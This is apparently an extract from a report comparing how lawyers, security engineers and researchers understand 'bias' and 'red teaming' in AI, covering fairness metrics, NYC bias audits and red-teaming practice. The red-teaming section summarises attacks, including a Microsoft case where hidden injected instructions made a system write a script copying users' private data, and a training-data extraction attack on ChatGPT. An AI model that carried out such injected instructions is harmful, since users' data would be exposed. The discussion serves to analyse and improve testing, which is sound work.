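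Nobody in this dispute has compared organisations that merged their safety and security teams with organisations that kept them apart. The arguments rest on examples and analogies. Most participants agree that somebody has to cover both kinds of problem, and they differ mainly over the overlap. Johnson and Kelly's compromise seems the most practical, because it keeps the evidence separate and still forces the two groups to meet. However, misuse by a legitimate user can still end up with neither group, since the safety team may regard it as an attack and the security team as a content issue. The pharmacy's launch file should therefore also name the person who decides what happens when a customer asks the chatbot about poison.

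## Bias and discrimination

The UK government decided that its AI Security Institute would not focus on bias, but it isn't obvious which work this excluded. Statisticians use the word for an error in an estimate, while researchers who study fairness in machine learning use it for differences between groups of people. Lawyers usually ask whether somebody has discriminated, which has its own legal definitions and defences.

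### An error, a difference or a legal wrong

In statistics, bias is the gap between what a method of estimation gives on average and the true value:

bias = E(estimate) − true value

E(estimate) is the average result over many repeated samples. Suppose 45% of the applicants in one group are qualified for a job, but recruiters overlook some of them and judge only 30% to be qualified. An estimate of the qualified share based on the recruiters' decisions has a bias of −15 percentage points. Using ten times as many decisions wouldn't reduce this bias, because they would contain the same mistake.

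Machine learning researchers often accept a little statistical bias to make a model less sensitive to the particular examples in its training data. They also use "bias" for a constant that each unit in a neural network adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. A lawyer who searched a company's emails for the word before a discrimination trial could find engineers discussing how much bias to add in one of these technical senses.

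Fairness researchers call a system biased when groups of people fare differently under it. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, surveyed how law, philosophy, social science and the quantitative fields use the word "fairness". Among the measures they describe are these:

- Demographic parity means that the same share of each group gets the favourable outcome.
- Equalised odds means that the system accepts qualified people at the same rate in every group, and unqualified people too.
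- Predictive value parity means that, among the people the system accepts, the same share of each group is in fact qualified.

Some researchers also count harms that acceptance rates don't capture. According to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), prominent audits examine consequential decisions such as hiring, while other work includes stereotyping in everyday interactions. A chatbot that always describes nurses as women would be biased in this sense even if nobody lost a job because of it.

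US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. Mulligan and colleagues mention lenders who base decisions on postcodes, which can hurt an ethnic group concentrated in a few areas. An employer can justify a neutral practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but still loses if it refuses an equally useful alternative that does less harm. The defences to disparate treatment are much narrower. An employer may insist on a particular sex or religion only if the job depends on it, and never on a particular race.

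EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating somebody less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A lawyer who finds a difference between groups would therefore still ask whether the rule is justified, while many researchers would report the difference itself as bias.

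American lawyers can start from a number in federal guidelines from 1978, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*, this four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Smaller differences can also count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant. EU law has no equivalent number.

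A security engineer's threat model has no natural place for bias, because it starts with an attacker and a screening tool that favours one group usually has none. The tool does what its developers built it to do, nobody has read or altered any data without permission, and the service is running. An attacker could still tamper with the training data to make a tool reject a group, or might steal a file recording applicants' ethnicity. Security measures can also disadvantage a group. If people in one group more often use conversion software whose watermarks set off hidden-text filters, they lose more interviews, but few threat models would prompt an engineer to check for this.

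### Three verdicts on one tool

Suppose a new customer tries the CV-screening tool on 500 applications from two groups, A and B, after a panel has decided who is qualified. In both groups, the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones, so its accuracy is still 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 200 |
| Qualified | 150 | 60 |
| Qualified and recommended | 120 | 48 |
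| Unqualified and recommended | 30 | 28 |
| All recommended | 150 (50%) | 76 (38%) |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

A machine learning researcher who checks equalised odds finds no bias, because the recommendation rate for qualified applicants is the same in both groups, as is the rate for unqualified applicants.

An American employment lawyer divides 38% by 50% and gets an impact ratio of 0.76, which is below four-fifths. The lawyer tells the customer to prepare a justification. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If the tool had recommended four more people from group B, the ratio would be exactly 0.80, but the difference would still be statistically significant and an applicant could still sue.

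A statistician checks what share of the recommended applicants are qualified. The share is 74% overall, but higher in group A and lower in group B. A recruiter who relies on the overall figure will therefore underestimate recommended applicants from group A and overestimate those from group B. On this measure the tool errs in favour of group B, the group the lawyer is worried about.

All three calculations are correct, and correcting one result can make another worse. Suppose the developers leave group A alone and change only the results for group B:

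| Change for group B | Recommended | Of whom qualified | Impact ratio | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 48 | 0.76 | 63% |
| Recommend fewer unqualified people | 60 | 48 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Add 24 rejected applicants at random | 100 | about 50 | 1.00 | about 50% |

Recommending fewer unqualified people satisfies the statistician, but the impact ratio falls to 0.60. The error rates also differ now, because the tool recommends 9% of the unqualified applicants in group B and 20% of those in group A. The random additions are adapted from an example that Mulligan and colleagues use to show a perverse way for a company to achieve demographic parity. They make the impact ratio perfect, but 24 people in group B get interviews only because they were picked at random.

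### The theorem and the COMPAS dispute

These conflicts come from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, TPR the share of its qualified members whom the tool recommends, and FPR the share of its unqualified members whom it recommends. If V is the share of recommended people who are qualified, then:

V / (1 − V) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

Half the people in group A are qualified. The tool recommends 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people, so it recommends four qualified people for every unqualified one, and 80% of those it recommends are qualified. Group B has 60 qualified people for every 140 unqualified ones. At the same error rates, the tool recommends about 1.7 qualified people for every unqualified one, so only 63% of those it recommends are qualified. If the error rates are equal and the shares of qualified people differ between groups, the share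 of recommended people who are qualified must differ too, unless the tool never recommends anyone unqualified.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this result for yes-or-no predictions. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem for scores in 2016. They considered three conditions. A given score should correspond to the same probability of a positive outcome in every group, people who turn out positive should have the same average score in every group, and so should people who turn out negative. Scores can meet all three only if the groups have the same rate of positive outcomes or the predictions are perfect.

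The theorems take the underlying rates as given. If the panel overlooked 30 qualified people in group B, the true share of qualified people in that group is 45% instead of 30%, and much of the conflict comes from the panel's bias in the statistical sense. The company can't tell from the table whether this happened.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a study of how Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether an arrested person will commit another crime. Among people whom the police did not arrest again within two years, the tool had rated black people high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score corresponded to the same risk of re-arrest whatever a person's race. Mulligan and colleagues explain that both sides described the tool's performance correctly. Because the police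 in Broward County arrested black people at nearly twice the rate of white people, the tool could not have given scores that meant the same risk for both groups and also wrongly rated both groups high-risk equally often.

Mulligan and her co-authors, whose backgrounds include law, statistics and computer science, blame part of the dispute on people using "fairness" without saying what they mean by it. They find the same problem with "algorithm". To most computer scientists an algorithm is a defined procedure that turns inputs into outputs, but some social scientists also include the people who choose the inputs and act on the results. The sociologist Angèle Christin found that probation officers changed the information they entered into risk-scoring tools until they got the score they thought a defendant deserved. A test of the calculation alone would miss this. Legislators who promoted the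 tools had another bias in mind, the prejudices and mental shortcuts of judges.

Mulligan and colleagues offer a "fairness analytic", a set of questions for a mixed team, such as what purpose fairness serves, whom it should protect, and whether the team is judging the scores, the judges' decisions or the whole process. They demonstrate it on the COMPAS dispute in hindsight, which doesn't show that it would help a team during a dispute. Clearer definitions didn't end the disagreement. Judges want a score to mean the same thing for everybody, while people who will not reoffend want an equal chance of avoiding a false alarm. In Carlile's terms, this is a pragmatic boundary because the groups have different interests, and the theorem made it easier to see.

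### New York City's "bias audit"

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced one official meaning of "bias" for employers through Local Law 144. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool for hiring or promotion must get a "bias audit" from an independent auditor each year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of them, then divides each rate by the rate of the most selected category. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a category that scores above the median of all applicants. For the 500 applicants above, the auditor would publish selection rates of 50% and 38% and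 a ratio of 0.76. The auditor doesn't need to know who was qualified, so the audit would show neither the equal error rates nor the gap between 80% and 63%.

New York City's law on automated employment decision tools sets no passing score for bias audits. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official FAQ, explains that employers don't have to take any specific action based on an audit's results. Other discrimination laws still apply, but a different city agency handles those claims. The final rule includes an example of a complete audit, for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that example, 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.33, and the ratio for white men is 0.47.

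The statistics used to compare groups also hide some differences between them. An early draft of the rule compared the groups' average scores, and the final rule compares the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither can reliably detect bias because neither captures differences across the whole range of scores. If half of each group scores above the median, the ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity. But the top tenth of scorers could still all come from one group, so an employer that interviews only them would interview nobody from the other.

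*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process around it. A tool with equal selection rates can be part of a very unequal hiring process if recruiters ignore most of the candidates it recommends from one group.

Employers mostly decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same model while only one needs an audit. Groves and colleagues (2024) found in *Auditing Work* that vendors of these tools had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups wanted the city to drop the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, warning that employers would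 use it to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept the condition.

### What happened to the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't treat a missing report as a violation, because the employer might not use a tool, might consider its tool out of scope, or might have hidden the report well. They call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

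Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below that threshold, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One explanation, from Wright and colleagues, is that a company's lawyers may advise that breaking New York City's law is safer than publishing. The maximum fine for not publishing works out at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the person suing. The data can't prove this explanation, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* describes companies' worry that litigators will exploit published figures.

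Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and reported that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is much higher than the earlier nine in 386 partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If 9 in 386 ratios were low and the low ones fell at random, about four audits in ten would still contain one. This comparison is only rough, because low ratios don't fall at random and the two collections differ. Supporters of the tools can therefore quote the nine in 386 while critics quote the 53%.

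Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. Suppose the customer with 500 applications had received 50 more from people who did not state their group. The selection rate for group B could then be as low as 76/250 or as high as 126/250, which puts the impact ratio between 0.61 and 1.01. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resemble the known ones, the figure falls to 28%.

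Auditors didn't even calculate the impact ratio the same way. The city's rule divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, usually because the auditor had chosen another comparison group. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's method was the unusual one, because lawyers and statisticians traditionally choose the protected group before they look at the data, whereas the city uses the data to choose the reference group. The auditor thought this destroyed the test's statistical validity.

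Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who also disagreed about what "auditor" means. Some thought an auditor should advise clients on how to reduce bias. Others thought giving such advice would compromise an auditor's independence, and two rejected the title for themselves. Some clients didn't collect applicants' ethnicity or gender because the information was sensitive, and then claimed that their tools couldn't be biased. Another client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. The city forbids auditors to use this kind of inferred data, but interviewees said the practice continued.

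The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also called the city's information line about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

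### When the correction is unlawful

If the customer wants to raise its impact ratio from 0.76 and the tool gives scores, the obvious technical solution is to lower the cut-off for group B until the tool recommends four more people. An American lawyer would reject this if the groups differ by race or sex, because federal law has prohibited employers since 1991 from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The change would reduce disparate impact by introducing disparate treatment. Mulligan and colleagues cite technical research that also suggests removing disparities in impact may inherently require disparities in treatment.

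The US Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black candidates, and it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The court held that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer may act on race to avoid a disparate impact lawsuit only if it has strong evidence that it would lose.

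The customer can still change the tool for everybody by dropping a criterion that the job doesn't need, such as an unbroken employment history, or by choosing another model that predicts equally well with a smaller gap between groups. But American courts have given little guidance on whether a developer may use applicants' race during training to produce a model that then treats every applicant alike.

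Researchers and lawyers also tend to disagree about leaving protected characteristics out of the data. Many lawyers find this reassuring because a company can more easily deny basing a decision on a characteristic it never recorded. Mulligan and colleagues explain that the approach fails technically because other information, such as an address, can reveal the same characteristic. The model can still reproduce differences between groups, and without the recorded characteristic its developers can no longer measure them.

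In the EU, a lower cut-off for one ethnic group or sex would ordinarily be direct discrimination. The law allows limited positive action to help disadvantaged groups. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented.

European companies also need a legal basis for collecting the data they would use to detect bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must also restrict access to the data, not share them, delete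 them after correcting the bias, and record why they needed them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to more companies and systems. Punzi and colleagues' toolkit for recruitment systems includes a question about compliance with Article 10(5).

The exception lets a provider handle the data but doesn't change discrimination law. A researcher could easily read "detect and correct bias" as permission to set a separate cut-off for each ethnic group, which is a standard correction in the technical literature. The lawyer who approved the use of the data may have assumed that the researcher would only look for the cause and retrain the tool. Unless someone describes the correction, they won't notice that they disagree, and the company could comply with the exception but break discrimination law. The AI Act also doesn't define bias or specify which measure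 of it to use, though Article 15 does address feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased results.

Punzi and colleagues' examples of evidence for recruitment systems include calibration across groups (scores are equally reliable for each group) and alerts when demographic parity (equal selection rates across groups) declines. Calibration and parity can conflict if the groups contain different shares of qualified people, so a provider that collects both kinds of evidence still has to decide which matters more.

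### The change in federal policy

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Rejected applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991 and the order did not repeal it.

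States can also set their own rules. Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers writing for an advocacy group, describe an Illinois law in force since January 2026 that prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions. The law covers AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if the employer didn't intend it.

The customer's impact ratio was 0.76 both before and after the order. A researcher would report the same disparity in both years, but a lawyer assessing legal exposure would have to lower their estimate of the chance of a federal investigation. "We see no disparate impact risk" could therefore mean that the tool has little disparate impact if written in 2024, and that the government is unlikely to investigate if written in 2026. Federal agencies might now even be more likely to object to the lower cut-off for group B than to the ratio.

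The change also offers a way to test Wright and colleagues' explanation. If fear of the EEOC was keeping employers from publishing their audits, publication should have risen after September 2025. If it didn't, employers probably fear private lawsuits more, or don't expect the city to fine them.

### Who misunderstood the audit

People have understood the words "bias audit" quite differently. Gerchick and colleagues quote a 2023 news report that the law required companies to prove that their software "is free from racial and gender bias". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". A city official checking whether an employer had complied would look for a recent audit and a published table. A job seeker who believed the news report would expect the city to have banned any tool with a ratio of 0.33.

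Many of the people involved understood the limits, however. In NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter on the draft rule complained that the audit "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group". The city openly states what the law doesn't require in its answers to common questions. Employers' lawyers understood the ratios well enough to worry about publishing them. The clearest misunderstanding was among clients who thought that missing data made bias impossible, and their auditors noticed it at once.

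Employers' interests and weak enforcement explain the record of Local Law 144 better than differences in vocabulary do. It is harder to find a decision that depended on a misunderstanding. An employer that declared its tool out of scope, or paid for an audit and kept it private, probably knew what it was doing. The city agency missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff found, but according to DLA Piper, the Comptroller blamed this on agency staff not following their own procedures or consulting the city's technology office.

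A buyer far from New York is more likely to misread an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that described tools as having "passed" its standards even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Suppose an employer in another state reads "Passed NYC bias audit" in a vendor's file. Its lawyer may think the city approved the tool, and its researcher may think the error rates are equal. Neither is true, and neither person has a reason to ask the other. If the vendor sent the counts instead, as in the table for groups A and B, the lawyer could calculate the 0.76, the researcher could confirm the equal error rates, and they would have to discuss which measure should decide the purchase.

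## Red teaming

Red teaming means assigning people to act as opponents so that an organisation finds its weaknesses before a real opponent does. In AI, the term now covers work ranging from breaking into a company's network to provoking a chatbot into insults. When a vendor's file contains the sentence "The model was red-teamed," the reader usually can't tell which kind of testing was done.

### From war games to chatbots

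The idea of red teaming is older than the name. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, mention the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union.

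After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind their own side's plans. An officer could do this without pretending to be the enemy, for instance by asking whether a plan solved the right problem. The armed forces were therefore already using "red teaming" to mean both imitating an enemy and questioning their own plans.

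Security engineers mostly adopted the first. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using independent evaluators to attack classified systems as an adversary would. In a modern exercise, the client and the red team agree on a goal, a time limit and rules about what the team may touch. At the company that sells the CV-screening tool, the goal might be to copy the applicants' files within four weeks. The team could send employees a fake login page, follow somebody into the office, or use one poorly protected computer to reach the next. The exercise also tests whether the company's defenders, the blue team, notice the attack. In a penetration test, which is narrower, engineers look for weaknesses in a particular system and list them.

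With generative AI, red teaming usually means writing prompts that make a model produce something its developer doesn't want. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a competition of this kind at the hacker conference DEF CON, where more than 2,000 volunteers tested eight language models. They tried, for example, to make a model insist on a wrong answer to a sum or reveal an invented credit card number. CSET reported that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to red teaming in the security sense. The volunteers didn't enter anyone's network, and no blue team of defenders tried to stop them.

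### Five definitions

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, gave the term official standing in the United States. The order mentioned red-teaming eight times (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*) and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The table compares this definition with four others. Two come from NIST's catalogue of security controls and its 2024 guidance on generative AI.

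| Where the definition comes from | Who tests | What they test | What counts as a finding | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked) | Usually a dedicated red team, often working with the developer | An AI system | Flaws and vulnerabilities, including discriminatory output and risks of misuse | Not specified in the definition |
| NIST's security controls | People imitating an attacker under agreed rules | An organisation's information systems | A way to compromise those systems | The organisation, which has to plan corrections |
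| NIST's guidance on generative AI | Experts, members of the public, or people working with AI tools | A generative model or system, before or after release | Harmful behaviour, or safeguards that fail | The organisation, after further analysis of the results |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | The model's provider, using its own staff or outsiders | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Evidence of a systemic risk | The provider |
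| Microsoft's AI red team | An internal team, with subject experts where needed | Models and complete products | Security weaknesses and harmful content | The product team |

Suppose a tester gets the screening tool's model to say that an applicant is too old for the job. This is a finding under the executive order, which lists discriminatory output among the flaws to look for, and probably under NIST's guidance on generative AI and Microsoft's practice. It isn't a finding under NIST's security controls because nobody has compromised a system. If another tester uses the upload page to copy applicants' files, that is a finding under the security controls but not under Article 55, because its testing duty concerns the model and the page isn't part of it.

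Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a possible risk to the whole EU market. Since August 2025 these companies have had to evaluate their models, including through documented "adversarial testing". The Act mentions red teaming only as an example of such testing, in an annex on documentation. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, lists red teaming alongside other methods, such as benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people do dangerous things. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A remark about one applicant's age would hardly fall under any of these.

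The company behind the screening tool probably has no duty under Article 55, but the supplier of its language model may. If the company copies the supplier's statement about adversarial testing into its own file, the statement still covers only the model as delivered, which the supplier may never have tested on CVs.

Developers have also disagreed about whether red teaming requires an opponent. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, explain that Microsoft's red team imitates ordinary users as well as attackers. In one test, its members played people in distress and watched how a chatbot answered. A security engineer who asked for that test's threat model would get a description with no attacker in it. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that it's probably worse for an ordinary user to stumble on harmful content than for an attacker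 to extract it deliberately. Most participants in a December 2024 workshop held by CSET (2025) thought that AI red teaming does involve adversarial methods, although some researchers and practitioners disagree.

### "The model was red-teamed"

Suppose two contractors spent three days typing 400 prompts into the language model inside the screening tool, and 12 of the answers broke the company's content rules. The company rewrote its instructions to the model, and somebody added "The model was red-teamed" to the launch file.

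A company's lawyer is likely to read a statement that its model was red-teamed as an assurance that the company searched for problems with reasonable care and corrected what it found. Whether a court could demand the contractors' report is a separate worry. CSET similarly observes that people often take "we will red-team this AI model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards, when it only means that someone will try to measure the model's safety.

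A security engineer would expect a list of attack paths, showing where the testers started, what they did at each step, what they reached and whether anyone noticed. The engineer would most want to know whether they got from the upload page to the applicants' files. A careful engineer would see from the word "model" that the contractors hadn't touched the upload page, but the same people often say "model" when they mean the whole product.

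The researcher would calculate a failure rate of 3% (12 of 400) and ask for the prompts in order to repeat them on the next version. That rate doesn't show how often the tool will fail with real applicants, because the contractors chose prompts they expected to cause trouble.

A clean result would be no easier to interpret. Suppose none of the 400 answers had broken the rules. If the prompts had been a random sample of what the tool receives in use, the researcher could look for the highest failure rate p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

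(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05

The upper limit on the rate of bad answers is about 0.75%, which would allow 750 in 100,000 applications. Even this limit doesn't apply, because the contractors' prompts weren't a random sample.

Trying each prompt once isn't enough. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer one time in 100, a tester who tries it once will miss the problem 99% of the time. After 50 tries the chance of missing it is still 61%, and it takes about 300 tries to bring that down to 5%. A three-day test done by hand leaves little time for this, which is one reason Microsoft's team built software to send prompts and score the answers automatically.

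Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a test, such as which version of the model the team will test, which threat it is testing for, how much time it has, and who is responsible for corrections. The contractors' answers would have shown that they never tried hidden text in a CV. Feffer and colleagues present the list as a starting point and leave its evaluation to future work.

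### What red teams examine

For the same study, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and analysed six exercises that companies and event organisers had described publicly, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The results cover practice up to early 2024, when companies were still working out what to test.

The testers' backgrounds and available time influenced what they found. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. In two other cases, red teaming lasted six or seven months before release. A company might therefore report that it had red teamed its model whether the model had passed an hour of improvised insults or specialists had spent half a year testing it on weapons and cyberattacks.

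Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with output whose harmfulness people dispute, such as hate speech or instructions for building a bomb. Nineteen dealt only with things that nobody wants from a working system, such as leaked private data, 14 dealt with both, and two with neither. Feffer and colleagues think that researchers spend too much effort on the disputed harms. Qi and colleagues' security researcher would still count the bomb instructions as a failure. Some of the variety in the survey comes from Feffer and colleagues' choice to search for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming".

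Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teams start too late and look at too little. They want red teaming to be an exercise in critical thinking again, and to cover seven stages from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. For the screening tool, it might ask whether recruiters will ever read the applications that the tool rejects, which prompting the tool would not reveal. The team would include lawyers, ethicists and managers. Majumdar and colleagues see today's focus on breaking the model as a step back from what security engineers already do, which is to examine buildings, employees and procedures as well as software.

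Majumdar and colleagues argue their case without counting how many red teams test only models. Microsoft's red team is a partial exception to model-only testing. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and many were attacks on whole systems. In one, the testers used prompts in a language that models handle poorly to discover the names of internal program functions. They then planted hidden instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions, and the script copied users' private data. Testing the model alone would have missed this. But the team was testing products that somebody had already decided to build, so Majumdar and colleagues' complaint that red teams rarely question the plan still applies.

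Microsoft's cases also show why a security engineer and a machine learning researcher may expect different kinds of report. In a product that processed videos, the team found an outdated component that let an attacker reach the company's internal resources by uploading a specially prepared file. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In another test, the team asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They requested each image 50 times and labelled the people by hand. Replacing a component could not fix the result of this test. Security flaws are usually reproducible and easier to rank by severity than harmful content. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that with harmful content, a team often doesn't know how likely a prompt is to cause the problem, why it does so, or whether everyone would agree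 that the result is harmful.

### Who acts on a finding

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for reducing them. Someone who hears that the red team has finished therefore can't tell whether anyone has corrected anything.

All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined uncovered problems, but none led a company to withhold the model. The companies tried to reduce the harm instead, though they often gave few details. Feffer and colleagues suggest that employees may hesitate to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it have no power to block one. These results may understate how often red teaming stops a release, because the search covered only public reports, and a company that abandons a model after a bad test has little reason to publish one.

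Findings by independent researchers often had little visible effect either. In one exception, a group found an attack that made ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, and told OpenAI 90 days before publishing. OpenAI made the attack harder and changed its terms of use to forbid it, but only after the paper came out.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming generative AI, who disagreed about what the work was. One, whose firm tests other companies' systems, described simulating hackers to find flaws in networks and software. Another, at a technology company, wanted to see how systems and users react, and stressed that this wasn't about stealing information. A risk management expert compared red teaming to content moderation done in advance.

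For some, red teaming meant checking for keywords on a list. One team of four divided up a list and made sure that a social media platform's comment-writing bot avoided the words on it. The risk management expert received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A keyword check can produce a long, tidy report even if no one has thought about what else might go wrong.

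Ren and colleagues also had to decide what counts as red teaming. They excluded two people who red-teamed AI in textile factories because these testers looked for faulty products rather than harm to users, though many engineers would call that work red teaming.

Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when serious problems are expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win. Another team found it could get into a weather prediction system and pause its sensors, and the team's furious managers ordered it to stop the attacks. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry at AI safety because it believed regulators would pursue only the worst.

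These accounts come from seventeen people, recruited partly through one another, so they can't show how common such pressure is. More than half of the testers had been doing the work for less than a year, and they may blame managers for decisions that had other reasons. Even so, the accounts describe conflicts of interest much more clearly than misunderstandings.

### Is testing for bias security research?

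Researchers outside the companies also test AI systems, and in the United States their legal position can depend on what they are looking for. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption covers good-faith security research, such as looking for weaknesses in voting machines, and nobody objected to its renewal in 2024.

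The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records a petition from Jonathan Weiss for a new exemption covering research on bias in generative AI models. Supporters included HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers. They wanted the exemption to also cover other harmful output, including sexual images and copyright infringement. They argued that someone who gets a chatbot to discriminate by race may not have found a security flaw, so the existing exemption might not protect them. AI companies could close researchers' accounts, limit the number of requests or block certain prompts.

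The supporters had trouble naming the research. The Hacking Policy Council first called it "AI alignment research". A group of academics proposed "trustworthiness" as a broader and more common word, and the council adopted it. The computer crime section of the Department of Justice and Senator Mark Warner both wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of such research.

Opponents thought the request was too broad. ACT, a trade association for app developers, complained that the supporters hadn't defined the research and that the exemption could damage every software market. The organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and televisions, so a right to bypass protection on AI systems might extend to films. A coalition of copyright owners objected that nobody had identified the technical measures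 at issue. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024), an official similarly asked the supporters which copyrighted work they had in mind: "Is it the system, prompt, or something else?"

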